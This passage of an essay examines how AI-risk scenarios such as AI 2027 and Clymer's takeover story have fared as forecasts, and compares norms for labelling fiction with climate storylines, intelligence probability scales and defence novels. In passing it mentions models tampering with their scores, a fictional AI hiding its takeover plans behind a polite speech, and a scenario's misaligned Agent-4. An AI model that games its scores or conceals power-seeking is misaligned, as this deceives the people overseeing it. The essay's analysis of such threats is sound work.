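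*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check of *AI 2027*, found that nearly everything the scenario had due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described the delay as "weeks, not months". But the scenario had come out only in April. If events due within five months took six, they were moving at about 83% of the predicted speed, and at that pace an event due in two years would come almost five months late. *Checking in on AI-2027* also acknowledged that these were the easiest claims.

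In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were well behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

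The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, which kept computing power from dominating and gave the lower figure. The result for task length depends even more on what progress is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error. Readers who compared progress with the published graph would have seen it fall well short of the forecast.

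A more basic problem with the 65% average, according to critics, is that a scenario can be nearly on schedule by most measures but far behind on the most important one. A contributor to the discussion on Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of software research, which drives the whole plot, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point. Benchmarks and data centres accounted for most of the 65%.

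In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. The team had removed some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, which had done badly. That makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but someone judging the team's record should count the old misses. The team also reported new misses. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, and as far as the team could tell, this hadn't happened. The biggest error was in how much the public would care about AI, though the team suspected that it had chosen a poor survey to measure this.

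*AI 2027 Tracker*, a record kept by an outsider, followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year and judged that the risks were arriving before the capabilities. Its stated purposes include creating a sense of urgency, so readers may want to check its more generous verdicts.

*AI 2027* looks more accurate when compared with other forecasts than when judged by its own percentages. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, with superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public furthest behind. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about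 $65 billion. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd concluded that *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though slightly too fast overall.

*AI 2027* did not outperform other forecasts on every measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and another group, examined a survey of forecasts for 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the survey's forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench scores, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. However, they predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue, while *AI 2027* was close for OpenAI.

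### Later changes of date

Kokotajlo's expectations about AGI have moved in both directions for years. According to the AI Futures Project, his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2029 by the time he wrote *What 2026 looks like*. It moved to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022. Most of the change therefore came before he had any inside knowledge of a frontier lab.

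After *AI 2027* came out, the team moved its dates later for most of a year and then earlier again. The table shows the changes, but its rows are for different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" would let the company do without its human researchers as well.

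| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

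*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) announced the April change with the remark "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The August dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), in which Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, gave January 2029. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The team admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before, so the new assumption may explain part of any difference from its earlier dates.

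The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

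If METR is right, the real speed-up had overtaken the scenario's by November, although in February this was the measure on which the scenario had looked weakest. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, so the new dates depend heavily on an uncertain number. The estimate also counts as a miss for the team, because less than three months earlier its most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The team's 2025 story may have described this part of 2026 better than its model did in August.

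### What a hit supports

A successful prediction should change a reader's mind only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than under another. In symbols, for any claim X,

odds of X after the hit = odds of X before × P(hit if X is true) ÷ P(hit if X is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an author is unusually good at forecasting AI capabilities, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a good forecaster would get a certain coding prediction right 60% of the time and an ordinary one 30%, a correct prediction doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Several correct predictions in a row on hard questions would raise it much further. Clymer's correct prediction that models would tamper with their scores barely changes the odds, because any informed person could have made it in February 2025.

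Now let X be the claim that advanced AI will try to take power. AI would probably write over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 whether or not X is true. Because the prediction was about equally likely to come true either way, its success barely changes the odds of X. Faster progress is not a reason to believe X, but it is a reason to worry more if AI might seek power, because it leaves people less time to make AI safe.

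The record therefore supports trusting Kokotajlo about the speed of AI progress more than about what AI will want. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that benchmarks and revenue can be graded rigorously, but that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Some predictions about behaviour are easier to check. *AI 2027* predicted that no AI in real use would behave as badly in 2025 as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had in 2023, and its authors concede that Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" might be a counterexample. But appalling statements don't show that a chatbot has a plan, and a model with a plan could be polite, like U3 in Clymer's story, which gives a heartwarming speech about humanity and apple pie.

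The failed predictions of catastrophe are also weak evidence, for a similar reason. Nearly everyone who fears an AI takeover expected to be alive in December 2026, as did people who think a takeover will never happen.

### Hits from stories that weren't predictions

Clymer said that his story wasn't a prediction, so it would be unfair to mark him down because there was no war over Taiwan. But it would be just as unfair to overlook that miss and then praise him for the code, as Labenz came close to doing when he credited the story with anticipating OpenAI's report on o3. Someone who counts only hits will find them in almost any story. If a story contains ten independent claims, each with a 30% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

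Readers who want to judge Clymer as a forecaster can use his actual forecasts. In his interview he gave about a 30% chance that AI would be broadly competitive with humans within a year. It wasn't, which was the result he had thought more likely. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Clymer's score is 0.3², or about 0.09, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One forecast is weak evidence of skill, but it tests his judgement better than anything U3 does in the story.

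His conditional account of how a takeover would happen remains untested, because AI neither caught up with people within a year nor took over. Neither the absence of a war nor his correct prediction about coding is evidence about whether that account is right.

Kokotajlo wanted people to check his scenarios, so his hits and misses should all count. But even a full count can mislead if readers see it only because the story did well. If 100 people write detailed futures and each has a 2% chance of looking remarkably accurate by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Many more people will read that one than the other 99. The other vignettes from the 2021 workshop would make a good comparison, because their authors wrote at the same time as Kokotajlo and under the same instructions.

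Another remedy is to ignore the work that made an author famous and score the next one. Kokotajlo does well on this test. *AI 2027* drew attention from the start, so nobody picked it out in hindsight, and it has since beaten most other forecasts of AI progress. Luck could still explain part of this, because the scenario's claims about revenue, coding and computing power aren't independent, and anyone who expected fast progress would have looked good in a period when most people expected too little. The scenario's prediction that Agent-4 will be found to be misaligned could be checked against a real system, but it isn't due until 2027.

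## What rules do other experts follow when they publish scenarios?

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and defence specialists also describe possible futures in detail, and they have rules to keep readers from mistaking a possibility for a forecast. Some climate scientists decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. US intelligence agencies define words such as "likely" as numerical ranges. Defence specialists who write novels label them as fiction and add source notes. None of these rules has worked completely, and that affects which ones alignment researchers should adopt.

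### Storylines without probabilities

In climate science, a storyline is a "physically self-consistent unfolding" of past events or of plausible future ones. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues gave this definition in *Storylines* (2018) and added, as Clymer did, that a storyline is not a prediction. Scientists who write one don't estimate its probability in advance. They focus on what would cause the events and whether those causes are plausible.

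One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. Heavy snow fell, then a warm front brought rain that melted it, and the resulting mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Scientists can ask what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. More moisture would reach the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn but more common in winter, when frozen ground absorbs less water. Winter snow is also colder, though, and takes more heat to melt, which could make the flooding less severe. The storyline shows which effects work against each other without giving a probability.

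Storylines can also separate what scientists know well from what they don't. Climate models consistently project that warmer air will carry more moisture, but their projections of winds and storm tracks differ. Researchers therefore wrote several storylines for Europe, each with the same amount of global warming but a different change in the winds. For winter storms in central Europe, the difference between the most extreme storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of warming. Readers need more than one storyline to see how much depends on the winds.

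Shepherd and colleagues hope storylines will help people prepare for disasters outside their experience, but their own evidence from New York is mixed. Reports had warned since 1995 that a hurricane could flood the city's subway, and later ones simulated particular storms. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, for about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and repairs cost about as much as building it had. However, the transit authority knew which tunnels were likely to flood and removed signal equipment from them before the storm. This may have allowed most of the subway to reopen within a week instead of a month.

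Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that storylines can look anecdotal and unscientific. They add that people overestimate the probability of the kinds of disaster that have happened recently, and a vivid storyline might have the same effect. Researchers usually reduce this risk by writing more than one storyline. The Swiss civil protection office prepares three scenarios for each hazard, ranked by severity. To indicate that a scenario is plausible, planners can state, for example, that a similar event has happened at least once somewhere in the world.

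A Dutch commission studying extreme sea-level rise considered each cause separately and set out the evidence so that others could challenge it. When other researchers later used a similar method and got higher figures, the Dutch flood-protection programme ordered a new study. In *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* (2024), Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues write that climate researchers increasingly accept storylines as a way to communicate risk.

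### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

If a scenario is published without probabilities, readers may supply their own. Climate scientists argued about this in the late 1990s, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing new scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie describe the dispute in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). Stephen Schneider wanted to include likelihoods because policy analysts would otherwise have to guess them. Others thought nobody could estimate likelihoods a century ahead, and that trying would mislead people about how predictable the future is. The IPCC gave no likelihoods in its 2000 report, explaining that a single "best guess" was neither desirable nor possible.

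The history of the next set of scenarios suggests that Schneider had a point. Researchers chose four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, for climate modellers to share. They named each after how much extra energy the Earth would be absorbing in 2100, so RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. Some people mistake the number for degrees of warming. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3°C.

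When RCP8.5 came out in 2011, it was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). That doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening, because researchers hadn't chosen the published scenarios as a random sample of possible futures.

Many people nevertheless came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more about climate change. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. But the team that built RCP8.5 had itself called it a business-as-usual case, though one with unusually high population and energy demand and low incomes. It was also the only one of the four scenarios without climate policy, so people could easily mistake one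 possible future without such policy for the expected one.

Pielke and Ritchie put more of the blame on the IPCC, which they say labelled RCP8.5 the single business-as-usual scenario in the set. Climate modellers had a good technical reason to use it, because a very large change in the climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Keeping a similar high scenario also let them compare results across decades. Neither reason had anything to do with how likely the scenario was, but people who read the resulting studies wanted to know what the world would be like.

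In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature*, asking scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Gavin Schmidt replied in *BAU wow wow* (2020), a post on the blog RealClimate, that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine with him but "not very substantive". Later that year Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that it matched total historical emissions to within 1% and argued that it was also the best match up to mid-century. The historical match is a weak test, because yearly emissions had roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, and when yearly emissions level off, the total takes a long time to show much difference.

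The IPCC had accepted the main criticism by 2022. In its report, quoted in the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5*, it said that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring risks but should not be presented as business as usual. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published a replacement set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They left out emissions as high as RCP8.5's, which they considered implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends.

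A month later, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that the IPCC had neither developed RCP8.5 nor called it wrong. But several news outlets repeated the claim, and *The Australian* reported that scientists had quietly scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts". Detlef van Vuuren, who led the new work, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome", but by then people had spent years learning to treat it as likely.

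The mistake also made progress on climate change look larger than it was. The new medium scenario has about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. Someone who thinks the world was once heading for RCP8.5 would credit policy and technology with that whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the medium scenario with the average scenario without climate policy, at about 3.5°C, which gives an improvement of 0.7°C. Even with RCP8.5 retired, the World Climate Research Programme warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 on the new highest path, because the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect.

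### What "likely" means in an intelligence report

Intelligence analysts can't avoid probabilities, since their readers want to know what another country will do. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced it, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent, which was much higher than the official had thought. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

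Kent wanted to give such words numerical meanings, but some of his colleagues resisted. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed fairly well about the meaning of "likely" and "probable". Clymer's word "plausible" is closer to the word that had divided Kent's office.

The current rules owe more to a later failure. In October 2002, US agencies produced the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that preceded the invasion. It used statements of confidence without explaining them, according to a short history by the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered that someone check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, and in 2007 this became part of Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and has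 this scale:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

On this scale, Clymer's 40% chance of an AI takeover is "unlikely", which agrees with what he said in his interview. The same word would also cover a 20% chance, and a reader who saw only the word might worry less than a 40% chance of catastrophe warrants.

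ODNI's directive requires analysts to separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. For example, satellite photographs of tanks near a border are information, and the conclusion that an invasion is coming is a judgement. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which is how well supported a judgement is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 50% estimate about a secretive government. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them.

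Research suggests that readers can misunderstand probability words such as "likely" even when a report defines them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that organisations define these words differently and have tested few of the definitions. "Likely" means 55–80% in a US intelligence report but at least 66% in an IPCC report. Readers of IPCC reports also tend to take the words as less extreme than the IPCC intends, and understand them better when the numbers are printed beside them. Ho and colleagues built new scales from how people already use the words, and readers understood these better than the official ones.

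Some people who know the official scale don't follow it either. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls it "restrictive and cumbersome" and thinks analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, meaning less than 30% of the time. The scale doesn't include "quite unlikely", and "less than 30%" covers two of its rows and part of a third. The same writer describes a customer who needed to know only that something was "likely, and more than probable", although the scale treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms.

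The Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages on their own in two of its main series of reports in 1976, according to a history published by the CIA. No way of expressing uncertainty can correct a bad judgement. The Iraq estimate would still have been wrong if every sentence had followed the scale, though policymakers might have seen more easily how little evidence supported it.

### Novels with endnotes

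Specialists in defence have long used fiction to argue about future wars. A review from Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, cites Hector Bywater's 1925 novel *The Great Pacific War*, which it calls remarkably accurate about the Pacific war that began some 15 years later. The review covers a more recent example, *Ghost Fleet* (2015), by Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, and August Cole, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In the book, China disables American satellites, sabotages American weapons with infected microchips, and occupies Hawaii.

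Singer and Cole say *Ghost Fleet* is fiction, not prediction. They also provide nearly 400 endnotes, and Defense One's *What Fiction Can Tell You About a Future War With China* (2015) reported that every technology in the novel had at least reached the prototype stage. The notes help readers check whether a weapon is real, but they can't show that China would attack, that so many American weaknesses would matter at once, or that the weapons would work as they do in the plot. Yet the notes made the novel's whole future more believable to one reader. HuffPost's review praises the mixture of real details and invented consequences for its "feeling of realness", and says the notes are evidence of the trends behind the novel's world.

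Singer himself weakened the book's label as fiction. In June 2015 he told Air Force leaders that the opening scene, a confrontation between an American patrol plane and Chinese ships, had happened in real life the month before. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Author Warns U.S. to Focus on China* (2015), he said events were making the book "potentially a work of prediction", though he hoped it would never come true. A reviewer for The Strategy Bridge (2015) wrote that the authors might call the book fiction, but their public statements suggested they thought this future possible or even probable. The reviewer also objected that the plot depends on an accumulation of American disadvantages, and the later recovery on convenient inventions.

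Military readers took *Ghost Fleet* seriously. A review in the Air Force's journal, Strategic Studies Quarterly, called it a "must read" for people interested in future conflict. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, Singer and Cole have claimed that the novel led to three government investigations of military weaknesses, changes in training, and testimony before Congress, and that a $3.6 billion programme for unmanned ships took its name from the book. They have an interest in making these claims. If the claims are right, some officials used the novel sensibly, because someone can investigate whether an enemy could tamper with microchips without believing that China will occupy Hawaii.

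Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, chose a form that looks much less like fiction. *The 2020 Commission Report* (2018) is written as the findings of an official inquiry into North Korean nuclear attacks on the United States in March 2020. In the book, North Korea shoots down a South Korean airliner by mistake, South Korea responds with missiles, and Kim Jong Un misreads a tweet by Donald Trump as a sign that an American invasion has begun. The main leaders are real people, but the cover calls the book "a speculative novel", and readers in 2018 could also tell from the date of the attacks that the events were invented.

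Lewis's book takes the form of an inquiry, which begins with a disaster and works back to its causes, so it is openly "written backwards", the method Kokotajlo complained about in 2021. The method suits an author who wants to show how several people's understandable mistakes could together start a war, though it is a poor way to find the most likely future. Because readers already know the ending, they can concentrate on where someone might have stopped the war. No such war happened in March 2020, but that is weak evidence about whether these mistakes are possible, since even a dangerous chain of events would probably not happen in any particular month.

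### Physics and regular readers

Climate scientists can base their storylines on known physics. Air can hold about 7% more moisture for each degree of warming, and engineers can use that figure when they design storm drains. A study of future storms, commissioned by the UK water industry, found consistent evidence from theory, detailed models and the weather in places that are already warmer. Nobody has an equivalent law for what a more capable AI will want, or records of past AI takeovers to compare with a new story. "Plausible" is therefore a weaker claim in Clymer's preface than in a climate storyline, where scientists can rule out events that break known physical laws.

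Intelligence reports have a different advantage. ODNI requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year, and officials who read the reports regularly can learn how analysts use the words and ask about anything unclear. Kent learned of the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia because a reader asked him. Clymer's readers on X had no training in what he meant by "plausible", and most will never ask him. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that expertise alone doesn't prevent misreading, because many of the people who misread it were climate researchers with access to its full documentation.

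## What norms should researchers follow when they publish fiction?

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of ODNI's directive for their stories. Some forum and employer rules apply to fiction, but none seems to require authors to say how likely a story is or which parts of it they believe.

### Rules that already exist

LessWrong requires very little of fiction writers. They don't have to add a preface, sources or a probability, so joec didn't break any rules by publishing a story without them. On its "Fiction" tag page, LessWrong explains that good fiction can capture intuitions that are hard to explain directly.

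The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, has general rules about honesty. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* tells members not to mislead and encourages them to make concrete predictions even when they are highly uncertain. Authors can also add an epistemic status to indicate how much of their reputation they are willing to stake on a text, according to the forum's explainer *Epistemic status*. An epistemic status would suit Clymer, who would presumably stake more on his account of how a takeover works than on his dates.

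The forum has also offered money for fiction through the *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*, which had $22,000 in prizes for stories and creative non-fiction. Entrants didn't need to say which of the two they had written. The organisers hoped for stories that would justify a note telling readers they could learn what a character knows by joining one of the movement's online programmes. A note like that gives a story more authority, whereas a disclaimer reduces it.

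Both forums have paid much more attention to text written by AI than to fiction. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong's moderators require authors to put AI-written text in a marked block, and they automatically reject posts that score too high on an AI detector. They want posts to be testimony, so an author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim shouldn't have to admit they never believed it. Fiction writers often have to admit that, as Clymer did when he called his story's weapon just an example. Readers expect some of this in fiction, but when a story includes a real chart, it is hard to tell which claims the author believes.

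Under the LessWrong announcement, one member suggested labelling whole posts by how much AI had contributed. Another replied that a "50% AI written" label would be useless because readers wouldn't know which half the author meant. Similarly, when admirers call a story "grounded", readers can't tell which parts they mean.

The moderators' experience also suggests that authors are poor at labelling their own work. One participant who helped to set the policy was surprised by how badly people, including some of the site's most respected members, judged whether they really endorsed text that an AI had edited. In July 2026, the EA Forum stopped requiring authors to disclose AI use and began scanning posts instead (*EA Forum LLM-use policy*, 2026). Scanning can't reveal whether an author expects a story to come true, so norms for fiction will have to rely on authors.

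Employers mostly care whether a researcher is speaking for them. MIRI's notice above Harms's essay, for example, attributes the views in it only to its named author. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, introduced a talk at Yale in March 2026 by saying that he works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. Neither work is fiction, but the same kind of disclaimer would fit above a story.

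Some employers also review what their staff publish. Clymer thought a lab would have made him run his story by lots of people. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Petersson suggested that a lab would surely let him write the story, if not publish it. Clymer answered that he would also have had a job to do and code to produce. If he is right, strict review will leave most of the stories to outsiders and former employees rather than make insiders' stories more careful.

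Academic researchers who use stories sometimes explain in an ethics statement how the stories should be read. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write five-sentence stories about products such as stress monitors and mental health chatbots. People who read the stories named harms across all 17 types in the study, while 79.1% of the answers from people who hadn't read any were about privacy and well-being. The ethics statement describes every story as hypothetical. That is enough for very short machine-written stories, which nobody would mistake for leaks, but readers of a story by a safety researcher need to know more.

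### Probabilities and sources

Clymer should have given his probabilities in his preface as well as in the interview. An author needs to give at least two, one for the outcome and one for the pace, because someone can think a takeover is likely but expect it to take 30 years. The author also needs to say which event each probability refers to, or people may apply it to the wrong one, as Petersson did.

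Many authors will object that they don't have a number, and that inventing one would make a guess look like a measurement. Some climate scientists leave probabilities out of their storylines for this reason. An author who has no estimate should say so, because that is useful for readers to know. But Clymer gave his estimates as soon as Petersson asked, so this reason didn't apply to him. A rough range is enough, and a fable about ants doesn't need one.

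Sources are harder to add without spoiling a story. Gwern solves this neatly in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a story about an AI takeover. The site's reading mode hides the notes, and readers can switch to an annotated version, so they can enjoy the story first and check it afterwards. At the top, Gwern calls it a "fictional short story" and names the areas of machine-learning research it draws on.

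Sources can also mislead, as when the endnotes to *Ghost Fleet* made one reviewer find the whole future it depicts more believable. Authors can reduce this problem by listing their main inventions beside their sources. Clymer could cite the biologists' warning, for example, and add that he made up the four-month schedule. Almost everything in a story is invented, so the list only needs to cover details that a reader might repeat as fact.

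### Secrets and employers

An author should also say whether a story relies on unpublished knowledge. When Clymer told Petersson that he couldn't give any more details about OpenAI, listeners had reason to suspect a secret. They would have had less reason if his preface had included a sentence about the story's sources.

A novelist can easily disclose whether a story uses only public sources, but this is difficult for someone who works at a lab. An employee may not be free to say that a story draws on confidential plans, and if everyone else writes "public sources only", readers will notice who doesn't. Even an honest employee may not know what the story draws on, because someone who has seen next year's test results can't easily imagine next year as though they hadn't. The norm therefore works best for people outside the labs. An employee can truthfully write something weaker, such as "nothing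 here should be read as information about my employer".

An author who says that a story doesn't represent their employer has to name the employer, which awkwardly draws attention to it. Labenz said that Clymer wrote in a personal capacity, then went straight on to praise Redwood. An author could leave the job out, and the Effective Altruism Forum tells members that they don't need expertise or credentials to post. But readers would soon find out where Clymer works, and some would wonder why he hadn't mentioned it. His job also gives him an interest in people taking AI risk seriously, which readers are entitled to know.

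Researchers would help readers by saying which parts of a story their work bears on. They could also say whether their employer reviewed the story, because a disclaimer such as "These views are my own" is less informative if a communications team has removed views it didn't like.

### Where to put the note

A careful note doesn't help readers who never see it. Clymer's original preface is about 170 words long and begins with the mechanic and the beauty of the stars. The words "not a prediction" come more than 90 words in, so anyone who quotes only the opening will include the part that establishes his job but omit the limit on his claim. The bibliography entry for Clymer also omits that disclaimer.

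The label and the most important number should therefore go in the first sentence and, if possible, in the subtitle or the short description that appears when someone shares a link. Gwern's description begins with the word "Fictional". *AI 2027* did less well, because its title names a year and its caveat about timing is in a footnote. The other forum's moderators sometimes ask members to change misleading titles, but even an accurate title can leave the wrong impression. "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" includes the word "might", but people will remember "2 Years".

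Moving the note may not make people believe the story less, since general warnings did little in the experiments on false facts in fiction. But a prominent note would at least reach the editors and podcast hosts who decide how to describe the story to their audiences.

### Interviews and later claims

Authors can't control how other people describe their stories, but they can correct mistakes. Clymer did this well at one point in his interview and badly at another. When Petersson asked how confident he was that OpenAI would "do it", Clymer checked what the question meant, then limited his answer to a world with human-competitive AI by the end of the year. When Petersson later spoke of seeing the events of the story "in just a 40% chance", Clymer replied "That's right" and moved on to whether such a scenario was plausible. He could have said that the 40% was for any takeover and that the one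 in his story was much less likely.

He deserves little blame for this, because it is awkward to correct someone about conditional probability while they are saying goodbye. Written corrections, such as the AI Futures Project's list of newspapers' errors, are easier, though fewer people read them. Authors can't correct every mistake, but they could reasonably be expected to correct an interviewer who is speaking to them and to keep a short list of common misreadings beside the story.

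An author who has said that a story isn't a prediction also shouldn't claim credit when parts of it come true. Otherwise the author can take credit for what the story got right while avoiding blame for what it got wrong. If the story includes background claims that the author seriously believes, the author can identify them in advance. The *AI 2027* team did something like this when it said that its guesses were much better grounded up to the end of 2026. An author who identifies the serious claims only later will be tempted to choose the ones that came true.

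### Details that could help someone cause harm

A story about a catastrophe can include a weapon without explaining how to make it. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators may remove hazardous information, even from fiction. Authors have a good reason to avoid vagueness, because specific events help readers find gaps, as Wei Dai did in *AI 2027*. But the useful gaps are mostly about what people and AIs would decide, not how to make a pathogen. Few readers could check the biology anyway, and authors should worry most about the ones who could.

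Authors are often poor judges of what is dangerous. Clymer isn't a biologist, and someone without training could include a harmful detail by accident or leave out a harmless one that the plot needed. Asking a specialist before publication would help authors avoid both mistakes. This norm also limits the one about sources. An author can mention that biologists have published a warning without giving readers a reading list.

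### Clymer's note, rewritten

Using only figures and explanations that Clymer or Labenz gave on the podcast, a new preface could read:

> This story is fiction. I think there is about a 40% chance of an AI takeover, and about a 30% chance that AI will be broadly competitive with humans within a year. This particular story is much less likely than either. If both happened, I imagine it would go roughly this way, but the weapon is only an example, and I'm not a biologist. My main evidence for the pace is public. I work at Redwood Research but speak only for myself.

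This version is half as long as the original and much duller. It leaves out the mechanic, the "worst nightmare" and the hope that the story will stay fictional. Clymer could put those back in a second paragraph, since an editor who cut that paragraph would remove only atmosphere.

He would need to check the sentence about evidence most carefully. The sources he cited on the podcast were public, but only he knows whether anything else influenced him. He also gave no deadline for the 40%, so a reader could take it to mean this decade or this century, and a better note would specify the period.

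### Objections from writers, campaigners and researchers

The writer Tim Boucher objects to compulsory fiction labels because he sees them as instructions to readers about how to feel and how far they may believe a text before belief becomes "dangerous". He also cites a court brief in which *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, argued that a label would ruin parody because parody works by briefly fooling people. Boucher adds that readers can't trust an unreliable narrator to admit being unreliable.

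He is right about much of this fiction. Clark's tale about a therapist for machines would gain nothing from a probability, and readers would probably enjoy *The Gentle Romance* less if it opened with a page of percentages. But Clymer wasn't trying to fool anyone, and he had already chosen to write a preface. The norms matter more the closer a story comes to a forecast. Real dates, a real chart and an author who works on the subject are good reasons to include a note. A story that is obviously fantasy, such as one with a talking insect, is better without one. Authors can also put most of the material after the story, where it spoils nothing.

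Harms raised nearly the opposite worry about *AI 2027*. He opened his essay for MIRI by complaining that people covering the scenario were "burying the lede", which he took to be that its authors saw a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years. If a researcher believes this, a page of qualifications could make readers think that nobody is very worried. Careful people may even add them because the plain statement is embarrassing.

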